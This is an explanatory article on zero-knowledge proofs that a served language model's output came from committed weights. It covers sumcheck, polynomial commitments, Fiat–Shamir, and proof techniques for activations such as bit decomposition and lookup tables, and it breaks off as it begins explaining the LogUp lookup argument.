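# Zero-knowledge proofs of language model outputs: how attention and activation functions are verified

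## What does a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's output establish?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure in which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. For a language model, the statement is that a fixed set of weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), run on a given prompt, yields a given output. The prover is usually the company that runs the model, and the verifier can be a customer, an auditor or a regulator.

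Such proofs are needed because most people use large models on someone else's servers, and nothing in the text they get back reliably shows which model produced it. A small model costs less to serve than a large one, so a provider has a motive to swap them quietly, as Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) observe in *zkGPT*. They note that ChatGPT users have complained of worsening answers and suspected such a swap, but had no way to check. *NANOZK*, a proposal for proving a model layer by layer, also lists cached replies and coarser rounding of the weights as possible shortcuts. Someone other than the provider may be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that substitute a cheaper model to save money, and attackers who tamper with the stream of tokens (the word fragments that a model takes in and puts out). Outside evaluators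 who have tested a model also cannot confirm that the provider serves that model to the public, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

If providers published their weights, anyone with enough hardware could check an output by rerunning the prompt and comparing the results. But companies treat the weights as trade secrets, and Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that fewer and fewer users can run current models themselves. So the verifier has to check a computation that it can neither see in full nor repeat.

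### The exact claim

Call the model's architecture $A$. It comprises everything about the model except the weights: the number of layers, the sizes of the matrices, the order of operations. Let $W$ be the weights, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the output. The provider has published a commitment $C$, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. The proof then establishes this:

> The prover knows weights $W$ and a random string $r$ such that $\mathrm{Com}(W; r) = C$ and $y = A(W, x)$.

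$A$, $x$, $y$ and $C$ are public. Only the prover has $W$ and $r$, which cryptographers call the witness. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the second condition as $f_\theta(x) - \hat{y} = 0$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\hat{y}$ for the output. This form is closer to what proof systems handle in practice, which is equations that hidden values must satisfy.

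The commitment to the weights $W$ matters as much as the computation, because it forces every reply to come from the same $W$. Without it, the provider could choose new weights for every request, possibly those of a small model padded with zeros to fit the architecture. The proof does not establish whether $W$ is the model the company advertises.

The word "knows" also has a technical meaning. For some widely used commitments, an adversary with unlimited computing power could open $C$ to any weights, so a claim that suitable weights exist would establish very little. Cryptographers therefore define knowledge through an extractor, an algorithm that can rerun a successful prover with different random challenges and recover the witness from its answers. If such an algorithm exists, the prover must have had the weights. This is the "knowledge" in zkSNARK, short for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive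 argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check, and "non-interactive" means that it consists of a single message. "Argument" means that the guarantee holds against provers with realistic computing power, which includes any prover a regulator will deal with.

### Commit, prove, verify

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) introduced the first proof system specifically for large language models, which consists of three algorithms. The provider and the verifier first need public parameters, which are numbers that the commitment scheme uses. In the first algorithm, the provider commits to the weights once and publishes the commitment. In the second, it runs the model on a prompt and builds a proof $\pi$ for that prompt and output. In the third, the verifier checks $\pi$ and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject.

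| Stage | How often | What the prover holds | What the verifier holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Once per model | $W$, $r$ | $A$, $C$, public parameters |
| Prove | Once per request | $W$, $r$, $x$, $y$ and every intermediate value | $A$, $C$, $x$, $y$ |
| Verify | Once per proof, or as often as anyone likes | Nothing further to do | $A$, $C$, $x$, $y$, $\pi$ |

A model's run on one prompt generates a huge number of intermediate values, which can reveal a good deal about the weights, so they are also part of the witness. In zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, the prover commits to the weights once, in advance, and reuses that commitment for all users. The rounded intermediate results depend on the prompt, so the prover makes a new commitment to them for every request.

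Pogorelec reports that FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model with 400 billion parameters, and that the commitment can then be used for roughly 16 million requests. A client downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads checks it in about 17 seconds. The prover does nearly all the computation, and the verifier needs neither the weights nor a graphics processor.

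### Completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge

Suppose a provider has committed to a private model with 13 billion parameters, and a regulator sends it a prompt.

Completeness means that the regulator's check accepts the proof of an honest prover, a provider that runs the committed weights and follows the protocol. In zkLLM this can fail in principle, because one step divides by the sum of a random number and another value, and that sum could be zero. Sun and colleagues show that the probability of this is at most on the order of $C'/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $C'$ counts the values in the operations involved and $|\mathbb{F}|$, the size of the number system, is about $2^{254}$. For a trillion values, the bound is about $2^{-214}$. No honest proof failed in their experiments.

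Soundness means that a false statement passes verification with only negligible probability. Suppose the provider saves money by answering the regulator with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the reply differs from the committed model's reply by a single token. Then $y \neq A(W, x)$, so the claim is false, and a provider with any realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. If the two models give the same reply, the claim is true, but the provider gains nothing from the swap, because it needs the large model's intermediate values to build the proof and so has to run the large model anyway. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any power of the security parameter $\lambda$, which the designers choose and which sets roughly the logarithm of the work an attacker would need.

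The regulator may check each proof correctly but also keep thousands of them and search them for traces of the weights. zkLLM calls such a verifier "semi-honest". The proofs are zero-knowledge if this search reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the model's outputs reveal. The definition uses a simulator, an algorithm that can ask for the outputs but never has the weights. If the simulator can produce fake commitments and proofs that no efficient algorithm can tell from real ones, then the regulator could have computed from the outputs alone anything it could compute from the real proofs. zkLLM states its privacy theorem in this form. The fakes do not contradict soundness, because the simulator can choose the random challenges or rewind the verifier and try again, and a real prover can do neither. The outputs still carry information about the model, as they do for every customer,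 and the architecture is public.

### Numbers a proof system can use

Proof systems compute in a finite field, most simply the integers modulo a prime $p$. With $p = 17$, the sum $9 + 12$ is 4, since 21 leaves remainder 4, and $5 \times 7$ is 1, since 35 leaves remainder 1. So 7 is the inverse of 5, equivalent to one fifth, and every number except zero has an inverse. Finite fields are useful because their arithmetic is exact, so an equation either holds or fails, without the small rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic. They also have finitely many elements, so one can be picked uniformly at random.

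The elements of a finite field have no size or order. In the field of 17 elements, $-1$ and 16 are the same element, so "greater than zero" has no algebraic meaning. This makes rounding and comparison awkward, though both are trivial for a normal processor.

Language models use floating-point numbers. To bring them into a field, designers quantize each number by multiplying it by a fixed scale and rounding to an integer. Sun and colleagues use a scale of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$, so 0.73 becomes 47,841 and 1.25 becomes 81,920. Adding two such integers requires no adjustment, but multiplying them gives 3,919,134,720, which carries the scale twice. To restore the original scale, the prover divides by 65,536 and rounds. The result is 59,801, which represents about 0.91249, compared with the true product of 0.9125.

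That second rounding, called rescaling, happens all over a quantized model. If the prover never rescaled, the integers would grow with every multiplication until they exceeded $p$ and wrapped around, and the result would be nonsense. Qu and colleagues use a slightly more general scheme in which a real number $x$ corresponds to an integer $q$ through $x = S(q - z)$, with a scale $S$ and an offset $z$ for each layer or tensor (a tensor is an array of numbers). Leaving out the offset, their rule for a product of $q_x$ and $q_y$ is

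$$q_{xy} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\, q_x q_y\right),$$

where the integers $C_1$ and $C_2$ form a fraction close to the required change of scale. A consequence for the formal claim is that $A$ stands for the quantized model, in integers, with these roundings as part of its definition.

### Checking a long computation at one random point

A verifier who had to inspect every intermediate value would gain nothing over rerunning the model. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma offers a way out. Let $f$ be a polynomial in any number of variables over a field $\mathbb{F}$, with total degree at most $d$, and suppose $f$ is not identically zero. Choose a point $r$ uniformly at random. Then

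$$\Pr[f(r) = 0] \le \frac{d}{|\mathbb{F}|}.$$

In one variable, this is the fact that a polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots. Two different polynomials almost certainly differ at a random point, because the lemma applies to their difference.

Suppose a prover and a verifier want to know whether two lists of a million numbers are identical. Instead of making a million comparisons, they can treat each list as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree just under a million and compare the values of the two polynomials at one random point $r$. If the lists differ in even one entry, the polynomials are different, and with a field of $2^{254}$ elements the chance that they still agree at $r$ is less than $2^{-234}$. With a prime near $2^{31}$, which computers handle much faster, that bound rises to about one in two thousand. Systems that use small primes therefore draw their random points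 from an extension field, a larger field built on top of the small one.

Proof systems for neural networks usually use another encoding, the multilinear extension. This is the unique polynomial that is linear in each variable and agrees with a table of values at all 0/1 inputs. A table with $2^{20}$ entries, about a million, needs 20 variables, so the total degree is at most 20 and the error bound falls to $20/|\mathbb{F}|$. The sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a large sum of polynomial values to a claim about the polynomial's value at one random point, relies on the same lemma.

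### Polynomial commitments

The verifier still needs to know the value, at a random point it picks, of a polynomial that encodes the secret weights. The prover cannot reveal the polynomial, but the verifier needs proof that the value is correct. A polynomial commitment provides this. The prover first commits to the polynomial. Later, for any point $v$ that the verifier names, the prover sends the value at $v$ with a short proof that it is the value of the committed polynomial. The commitment must be binding, so that no efficient prover can open it to a different polynomial, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the polynomial.

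zkLLM uses a scheme called Hyrax, which builds on Pedersen commitments. A Pedersen commitment to numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is a single point on an elliptic curve,

$$C = s_1 G_1 + s_2 G_2 + \dots + s_n G_n + rH,$$

where the $G_i$ and $H$ are public points and $r$ is random. The term $rH$ makes $C$ look like a random point, whatever the $s_i$ are. To open $C$ in two ways, a cheating prover would have to find a hidden relation between the public points, which amounts to solving the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently on an ordinary computer. The best general attack takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, which is why a field of about $2^{254}$ elements gives some 127 bits of security and no more.

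Hyrax arranges $D$ values in a square and commits to each row, so the commitment grows with $\sqrt{D}$. Sun and colleagues report an 11 MB commitment for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, whose weights take up about 26 GB at two bytes each. Hyrax also needs no trusted setup, the procedure in which someone generates the public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy that number. Hyrax relies on discrete logarithms, which would not withstand quantum computers, while FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects these to withstand quantum computers.

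### From a conversation to a single message

The protocol so far has been interactive. The prover commits to something, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and this repeats for many rounds. The prover must commit before it learns the challenge. If a cheating prover knew the challenge $r$ in advance, it could replace the correct polynomial $f(X)$ with $f(X) + c(X - r)$, for any nonzero constant $c$. The two polynomials agree only at $r$, which is the only point the verifier checks.

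The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the verifier from the conversation. Both parties agree on a cryptographic hash function $H$, which turns any input into a string that looks random. Wherever the protocol calls for a challenge, the prover computes one itself:

$$r_i = H(\text{architecture}, C, x, y, m_1, \dots, m_i),$$

where $m_1, \dots, m_i$ are the messages it has produced up to that point. It cannot learn $r_i$ until it has fixed those messages, and if it changes any of them, the challenge changes too. The finished proof is simply the list of messages. A verifier recomputes each hash and makes the same checks as before. The hash has to cover the whole public statement, including the commitment and the output, since a prover may be able to adjust whatever it leaves out after seeing the challenge.

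The transform weakens soundness. In an interactive proof, a cheating prover gets one attempt per challenge, and the verifier notices failures. When a hash function generates the challenges, the prover can privately vary its first message and retry as often as its hardware allows. An error probability of one in two thousand would then offer no protection, since a few thousand attempts take almost no time, so designers require probabilities like $2^{-100}$. The usual security proof also treats the hash function as truly random, which is an idealization.

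In return, anyone can download the same non-interactive proof and check it offline, as Qu and colleagues stress. Their proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is 101 KB. Some rival schemes cannot use the Fiat–Shamir transform, and in those the prover and verifier exchange gigabytes for each proof. ZK-DeepSeek, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), also uses Fiat–Shamir to obtain its zkSNARKs.

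### What happens in a forward pass

This leaves $A$ itself to describe. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and one run of a transformer over a sequence of tokens is called a forward pass. For proof systems, the steps of a forward pass are either arithmetic or non-arithmetic. Arithmetic operations, such as matrix products, consist only of additions and multiplications. Non-arithmetic operations, such as rounding, square roots and exponentials, cannot be expressed as low-degree polynomials.

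The restriction to low-degree polynomials matters because every function on a finite field agrees with some polynomial. For example, ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, sends half the field to zero. Any polynomial that matches it therefore has at least $p/2$ roots and a degree of at least $p/2$, so Schwartz–Zippel gives an error bound no better than one half.

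The steps, in order:

1. Embedding (arithmetic). The model replaces each of the $s$ tokens by a row of $d$ numbers from a table, which gives a matrix $X$ with $s$ rows. Selecting a row is the same as multiplying the table by a vector with a single 1 in it. Both zkLLM and zkGPT skip this step and treat the embedded prompt as the public input.

2. Queries, keys and values (arithmetic). The attention mechanism, which carries information between positions in the text, begins with three matrix products: $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$ and $V = XW_V$. A layer has several attention "heads", each with its own three weight matrices.

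3. Attention scores (arithmetic). The product $QK^\top$ contains one score for every pair of positions, and a high score means that the later position will draw heavily on the earlier one. The model divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the width of a head. That is a known constant, so designers can absorb it into the quantization scale. In models that generate text, each position uses only the scores for itself and the positions before it.

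4. Softmax (non-arithmetic). Softmax exponentiates a row of scores and divides by the sum, so that the row adds up to 1. Both the exponential and the division are trouble, and every output depends on the entire row. The products that follow, with $V$ and then with an output matrix $W_O$, are arithmetic again.

5. Feed-forward layer (mixed). Each position's numbers pass through a matrix product, an activation function and another matrix product. The products are arithmetic and the activation is non-arithmetic. Older networks use ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Many newer models use SwiGLU, which multiplies one number by $z \cdot \mathrm{Sigmoid}(\beta z)$ for another number $z$, and the sigmoid contains an exponential.

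6. Normalization (non-arithmetic). To keep the numbers in a stable range, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a row and divides by $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var} + \epsilon}$, where Var is the variance of the row and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. It then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a common variant, leaves out the mean. Either way there is a square root and a division. Most models normalize twice in each layer, once for attention and once for the feed-forward part.

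7. Next-token choice (mixed). After the last layer, one more matrix product gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, which is arithmetic. Picking the token with the highest score requires comparisons, which are non-arithmetic, and random sampling requires the exponentials of another softmax as well.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat in every layer, and a large model has dozens of layers. Quantization also adds rescaling after the multiplications, another non-arithmetic operation, which textbook descriptions omit. zkLLM combines this rescaling with the activation function that follows.

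Sun and colleagues construct the proof backward, from the model's output to its prompt. It begins with a claim about the output $y$. The protocol reduces this to a claim about the values that entered the last operation, then to one about the operation before that, and so on back through the layers until only claims about the prompt and the weights remain. The verifier has the prompt and checks the claims about it directly. For the weights, the prover opens the commitment from the first stage at the random points produced by the reductions.

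## Why are matrix products cheap to prove and activations expensive?

A prover can show that a large matrix product is correct with far less work than it took to compute the product. An activation function takes a processor almost no time to compute, but proving the result takes many times longer. The difference comes from the sumcheck protocol, which suits matrix products very well but works only for polynomials of low degree.

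### Turning a table into a polynomial

Sumcheck needs polynomials, so each matrix first has to become one. Take a table with two entries, $a_0$ and $a_1$. Its multilinear extension is

$$\tilde a(u) = (1-u)\,a_0 + u\,a_1.$$

This equals $a_0$ at $u=0$ and $a_1$ at $u=1$. At any other field element it is a mixture of the two. A longer table needs one variable for each binary digit of an entry's position. For a table $A$ with $2^d$ entries,

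$$\tilde A(u) = \sum_{i \in \{0,1\}^d} A_i\, e(u,i), \qquad e(u,i) = \prod_{k=1}^{d} \bigl(u_k i_k + (1-u_k)(1-i_k)\bigr).$$

If $u$ consists of zeros and ones, the weight $e(u,i)$ is 1 for $i=u$ and 0 for every other $i$, so the polynomial agrees with the table. At other points, nearly every entry has nonzero weight, so changing one entry changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere. The polynomial for a matrix has one group of variables for the row number and another for the column number.

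### Sumcheck, round by round

Let $g$ be a polynomial in $v$ variables. The prover claims that $H$ is the sum of its values at all $2^v$ inputs made of zeros and ones:

$$H = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}^v} g(b), \qquad b = (b_1, \dots, b_v).$$

The verifier does not want to add up $2^v$ terms. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, describes how $v$ short rounds replace the addition:

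1. The prover sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$ in one variable, which should equal the sum of $g(X, b_2, \dots, b_v)$ over all the other variables. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = H$ and that the degree is no higher than it should be. It then sends a random number $r_1$.
2. The prover sends $g_2(X)$, which should equal the sum of $g(r_1, X, b_3, \dots, b_v)$. The verifier checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = g_1(r_1)$ and sends a random $r_2$.
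3. The rounds continue in this way, and each one fixes another variable at a random number. After the last round there is nothing left to sum. The verifier evaluates $g$ once, at $(r_1, \dots, r_v)$, and checks that the result is $g_v(r_v)$.

If $H$ is wrong, the correct $g_1$ would fail the first check because it adds up to the correct total, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. If the degree is at most $d$, the two polynomials agree at $r_1$ with probability at most $d/|\mathbb{F}|$. If they disagree there, the prover enters round 2 with a false claim about $g_1(r_1)$ and faces the same problem. After the last round, the verifier checks the final claim against $g$ itself. Over all $v$ rounds, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong $H$ is at most $vd/|\mathbb{F}|$.

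Each message contains only $d+1$ numbers. The sums used to compute the messages halve in length every round, so for polynomials like those below, the prover's total work is proportional to $2^v$, as is the work of adding up the original sum once.

### The check for a matrix product

Let $C = AB$, where $A$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns and $B$ has $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Then for all field elements in $u$ and $v$,

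$$\tilde C(u, v) = \sum_{i} \tilde A(u, i)\, \tilde B(i, v),$$

where $i$ runs over the $n$ positions in binary. Thaler's proof is short. When $u$ and $v$ are row and column numbers in binary, this is the definition of a matrix product. Both sides are multilinear in $u$ and $v$, and only one multilinear polynomial agrees with a given table, so the two sides are equal everywhere. The verifier therefore picks $u$ and $v$ at random, and the parties run sumcheck on the right-hand side. That takes $\log_2 n$ rounds.

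Here is an example modulo 97:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier picks $u = 2$ and $v = 3$. For $u = 2$, the row weights are $1-2=-1$ and $2$, which reduce $A$ to the single row $-(1,2) + 2\,(3,4) = (5,6)$. For $v = 3$, the column weights are $-2$ and $3$, which reduce $B$ to the single column $(8,10)$. The right-hand side is $5 \cdot 8 + 6 \cdot 10 = 100$, which is 3 modulo 97. On the left-hand side, the column weights reduce the two rows of $C$ to 28 and 64, and the row weights combine these into $-28 + 2 \cdot 64$, which is also 100.

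The index $i$ has one binary digit here, so sumcheck takes one round. The prover sends

$$g(X) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 2X^2 + 18X + 40.$$

The verifier confirms that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$, as required, and picks $r = 10$. This gives $g(10) = 420$, or 32 modulo 97. Two claims remain, $\tilde A(2,10) = 15$ and $\tilde B(10,3) = 28$, and these values multiply to 420, which matches $g(10)$.

Suppose the prover reports 51 instead of 50 in the last entry of $C$. That entry has weight $2 \cdot 3 = 6$, so the left-hand side becomes 106, or 9 modulo 97, while the right-hand side is still 3. The correct $g$ then fails the first check. The prover can send another quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, but it agrees with the correct one for at most two of the 97 possible values of $r$. The false entry could also go undetected if the verifier picked $u=0$ or $v=0$, because its weight is $uv$.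 This happens for 193 of the 9,409 possible pairs, just under the Schwartz–Zippel bound of 2/97. In a field with $2^{254}$ elements, both risks are negligible.

This plain form of the protocol leaks information because the coefficients 2, 18 and 40 depend on the hidden matrices. Sun and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge version of sumcheck, which adds very little computation.

### What the proof of a product costs

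Computing $C = AB$ in the usual way takes $mnp$ multiplications. To prove the result, the prover shrinks $A$ to one row, which takes about $mn$ multiplications, and $B$ to one column, which takes about $np$. The sumcheck then involves only $n$ products, so the total is $O(mn + np)$. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a weight matrix that turns 4,096 numbers per token into 16,384, computing the product takes 69 billion multiplications. The shrinking and sumcheck together take about 71 million, roughly a thousandth as many. With a single token there is no saving, because the prover has to go through the whole weight matrix either way.

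In Thaler's experiments, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices in a field of $2^{61}-1$ elements took 9.11 seconds, and the proof added 0.03 seconds. Multiplying them as ordinary integers took 2.17 seconds, so the switch to a finite field added far more time than the proof. The proof's small overhead depends on the identity for $\tilde C$. When Thaler instead treated the product as a circuit of separate additions and multiplications, the prover needed 37.85 seconds for matrices of only 512 × 512, about six times as long as evaluating the circuit. These times exclude polynomial commitments, which a prover with secret weights also needs.

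In an older and even simpler test by Rūsiņš Freivalds, the verifier picks a random vector $x$ and compares $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. But the verifier needs all three matrices, so for a model with dozens of layers, the provider would have to send the weights and every intermediate matrix.

### Chaining the layers

Sumcheck leaves the verifier with claims such as $\tilde A(2,10) = 15$ and $\tilde B(10,3) = 28$. If $B$ is a weight matrix, the prover opens its commitment at the point $(10,3)$. If $A$ is the output of an earlier layer, the verifier has never seen it. But $A$ is then itself the result of a computation, say $A = XW$, so the parties run sumcheck again, this time on

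$$\tilde A(2,10) = \sum_i \tilde X(2,i)\, \tilde W(i,10).$$

That leaves one claim about $W$, which the verifier checks against the commitment, and one about $X$. The prover and verifier repeat the process on the claim about $X$ until $X$ is the embedded prompt, which the verifier has. Working backward in this way is the idea behind the GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008. As long as every operation is arithmetic, the prover does not send or commit to the intermediate matrices.

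In a transformer, the queries, keys and values all come from the same $X$, and each layer also adds its input to its output, so the verifier has several claims about one matrix at different points. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) merges these claims in pairs. For the claims $\tilde X(r_1) = a_1$ and $\tilde X(r_2) = a_2$, the verifier picks a random $\eta$, and one further sumcheck reduces the combination $\eta a_1 + a_2$ to a single claim at a new point. If either claim is false, the error cancels out in the combination with probability at most $1/|\mathbb{F}|$.

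The transcript for a chain of matrix operations grows with the number of operations. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, compress it with a second proof that the first is valid. For $M$ operations on $n \times n$ matrices, their prover takes $O(Mn^2)$ time, and the proof size and verification time are $O(\log(Mn))$.

### Where the chain breaks

Sumcheck also handles some activation functions. If a layer squares each number in a table $Z$, the output $Y$ satisfies

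$$\tilde Y(r) = \sum_{i} e(r,i)\, \tilde Z(i)^2.$$

The summand has degree 3 in each variable, so the prover sends four numbers per round instead of three. For an activation of degree $d$, the prover sends $d+2$ numbers per round, and its work grows with $d$.

ReLU is far outside this range. It is zero on half the field, so its degree is at least $p/2$, and in a field of $2^{254}$ elements each message would contain about $2^{253}$ numbers. Requiring the right answer only for 16-bit inputs still leaves a degree of at least 32,769, because ReLU is zero at 32,769 of those 65,536 inputs.

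Rounding at a scale of 65,536 maps 65,536 consecutive inputs to each output value, so a polynomial that computes it exactly must have degree at least 65,536. The exponential has no direct counterpart in a finite field, so a quantized model uses a scaled and rounded version. If inputs and outputs both have a scale of 65,536, every input below about −11.8 gives zero. On a range that extends down to −20, a polynomial for this function has more than 500,000 roots, and its degree is at least that high.

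The prover usually avoids proving the function directly by committing to its output and then proving a simpler relation between input and output.

### Proving ReLU bit by bit

Suppose $z$ is an integer between −32,768 and 32,767, and the prover wants to show that $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. It commits to 16 bits $b_0, \dots, b_{15}$ with

$$z = -2^{15} b_{15} + \sum_{j=0}^{14} 2^j b_j.$$

The last bit, $b_{15}$, is the sign: it is 1 if $z$ is negative. The proof then has to cover these constraints:

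| Constraint | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| $b_j(b_j - 1) = 0$ | Each $b_j$ is 0 or 1 | 16 |
| The sum above equals $z$ | The bits belong to $z$ | 1 |
| $a = (1 - b_{15})\,z$ | The output is $z$ or 0, depending on the sign | 1 |

That makes 16 committed bits and 18 constraints for an operation that a processor does with one comparison. Each constraint has low degree, so sumcheck can verify them together.

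In a quantized model, $z$ usually comes out of a matrix product and includes the scale factor twice, so it may have 32 bits. The prover then commits to all 32 and drops the lower 16 to restore the scale. Rounding adds no further work once the prover has committed to the bits, but each value now needs 32 bits and 34 constraints. The product of 1,024 tokens with the matrix above has 16.8 million entries, so the prover commits to 537 million bits. By comparison, the sumcheck for the product itself took 71 million multiplications.

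The decomposition must also be unique. Seven bits can represent every number below 97, but they go up to 127, so modulo 97 the element 5 has two decompositions, the bits of 5 and the bits of 102. The elements 49 to 96 stand for negative numbers, so a sign test on the bits would treat anything above 48 as negative. A cheating prover could therefore submit the bits of 102 and have the verifier accept 0 as the ReLU of 5. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, describe this problem for decompositions that use the full bit length of the field, and prevent it with an additional proof that the decomposed number is less than $p$. The problem does not arise in the 16-bit example, because the field is much larger than the range of $z$.

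Bit decomposition was the standard method for several years. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) applied it to image-recognition networks and, according to Peng and colleagues, needed only one decomposition per number for both ReLU and the pooling step after it. In *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), the prover instead supplies a number $y$ for each input $z$ and shows by sumcheck that $y^2 = z^2$. A range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies in a given interval, then establishes that $y$ is not negative. So $y$ is the absolute value of $z$, and $(z + y)/2$ is the ReLU. This avoids an explicit sign bit, but the range proof used, Bulletproofs, still works with the bits of $y$.

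The system in *Bionetta* (2025) requires public weights and writes them into the constraints as constants, so matrix products add no constraints. A ReLU computed by bit decomposition, however, adds about 254, one for each bit of a field element.

Functions more complicated than ReLU need further arithmetic on the bits. Hao and colleagues examined Mystique, a 2021 system that converts field elements to bits and evaluates such functions as Boolean circuits. Each exponential, division or inverse square root took between 3,000 and 11,000 multiplication gates. In a proof of one run of ResNet-101, an image-recognition network, the non-linear functions took about 8 minutes, more than 80% of the total time. Transformers are much harder to prove because they have exponentials in every attention head and inverse square roots in every normalization.

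### Replacing the activation with a polynomial

Designers can also change the model. According to Peng and colleagues, SafetyNets (2017) supported only networks with quadratic activations. Several later systems approximated common activation functions with polynomials.

For ReLU, the fit is poor. On the interval from −8 to 8, the best quadratic approximation is

$$q(x) = \frac{x^2}{16} + \frac{x}{2} + \frac{1}{2},$$

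which is off by up to 0.5. The sharp corner at zero is hard for any polynomial, and the error shrinks only in proportion to one over the degree. At degree 16 it is still about 0.07, and an error below 1/65,536, one step of the quantized scale, would require a degree of around 73,000. Smooth functions such as GELU are much easier to approximate within a fixed interval. Outside the interval, however, any such polynomial soon goes wrong. At $x = -80$ the quadratic above gives 360.5, where ReLU gives 0, so one unusually large activation can ruin a forward pass.

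Polynomials do not remove the need for rounding either. If $x$ carries a scale of $2^{16}$, then $x^d$ carries $2^{16d}$, and at degree 16 the numbers no longer fit into a 254-bit field. The scale also grows across layers. *Bionetta* describes keras2circom, an older tool that cannot rescale between layers and so has to fit the scales of all layers into one field element. With 30 layers, the scale per layer can be at most about 340, which leaves between two and three decimal places. More precision requires rescaling, which is a non-arithmetic operation.

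The 2026 paper by Liang and colleagues takes the redesign further than most with Homomorphic–Nonhomomorphic Decomposition (HND), a transformer architecture in two parts. Apart from rounding, the backbone uses only additions and multiplications, and small correction networks supply the values that would otherwise require a division or a square root. Each activation becomes a quadratic, $az^2 + bz$. Softmax is replaced by products of queries and keys, scaled by correction values. The paper proves the backbone's computation with GKR, one transformer layer at a time.

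The proof treats the correction values as public inputs and does not show that the correction networks produced them. Someone else has to check them, because a prover could otherwise use wrong corrections to get a valid proof of a wrong output. The proof does not cover rounding either. The prover publishes the quotient and remainder of every rescaling, and a separate party checks each one. For a model with 32 million parameters and a text of 8 tokens, that means 259,728 integers per block. Because the whole calculation is public, the scheme keeps neither the model nor the input confidential.

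For that small model, proving one block took about 41 seconds. Checking the proof took 0.207 seconds, while recomputing the block took 0.091, so the verifier saves no time, though it does not need to store the weights. Some runs of the larger HND models also produced infinite or undefined values in tests of how well they predict text. This is limited evidence from an unoptimized prototype, but it suggests that a model designed to make proving easier still needs another way to handle rounding. A provider would also have to train such a model first.

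### Why lookup tables took over

A quantized activation has a finite number of possible inputs, so the prover and verifier can write down a public table of every permitted input and its output. The prover then uses a lookup argument to show that each of its hidden input-output pairs appears in the table. This reproduces the quantized function exactly, so the model doesn't need to change. The table's contents don't affect the amount of proving work, so GELU or an exponential takes no more work than ReLU. A whole layer can also share one table. For 16-bit inputs, the 16.8 million activations in the example above can all use the same 65,536 rows.

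The main obstacle is table size, since a table with a row for every element of a 61-bit field would have $2^{61}$ rows. Hao and colleagues split each number into digits of 5 to 12 bits, so each table has between 32 and 4,096 rows. Their proofs of common activation functions ran 50 to 179 times faster than Mystique's. With 8-bit digits, *Bionetta* cuts a ReLU from about 254 constraints to about 32.

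*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) analyses a typical fragment from ezkl, a toolkit that turns trained models into proof circuits. One kind of constraint covers the linear layer, and six more cover the ReLU and the rescaling, including lookups for each digit and for the sign. Some of these are redundant, for instance when the next layer already enforces a tighter range. The rest are needed because a lookup table can only check single digits, so the prover must also show that the digits combine to give the original number.

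## How does a lookup argument prove an activation function?

To prove a layer's activations with a lookup table, the prover has to show that every input-output pair in a long hidden list matches a row of the table, without revealing which row. Most current systems reduce this to one equation between two sums of fractions.

### Membership as an equation

Let $S_1, \dots, S_D$ be the hidden list and $T_1, \dots, T_N$ the table, whose entries are all different. Every $S_i$ appears in the table exactly when there are field elements $m_1, \dots, m_N$ such that

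$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{X + S_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{m_j}{X + T_j}$$

holds as an identity between functions of $X$. Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, proves this identity and builds on it the lookup argument now known as LogUp.

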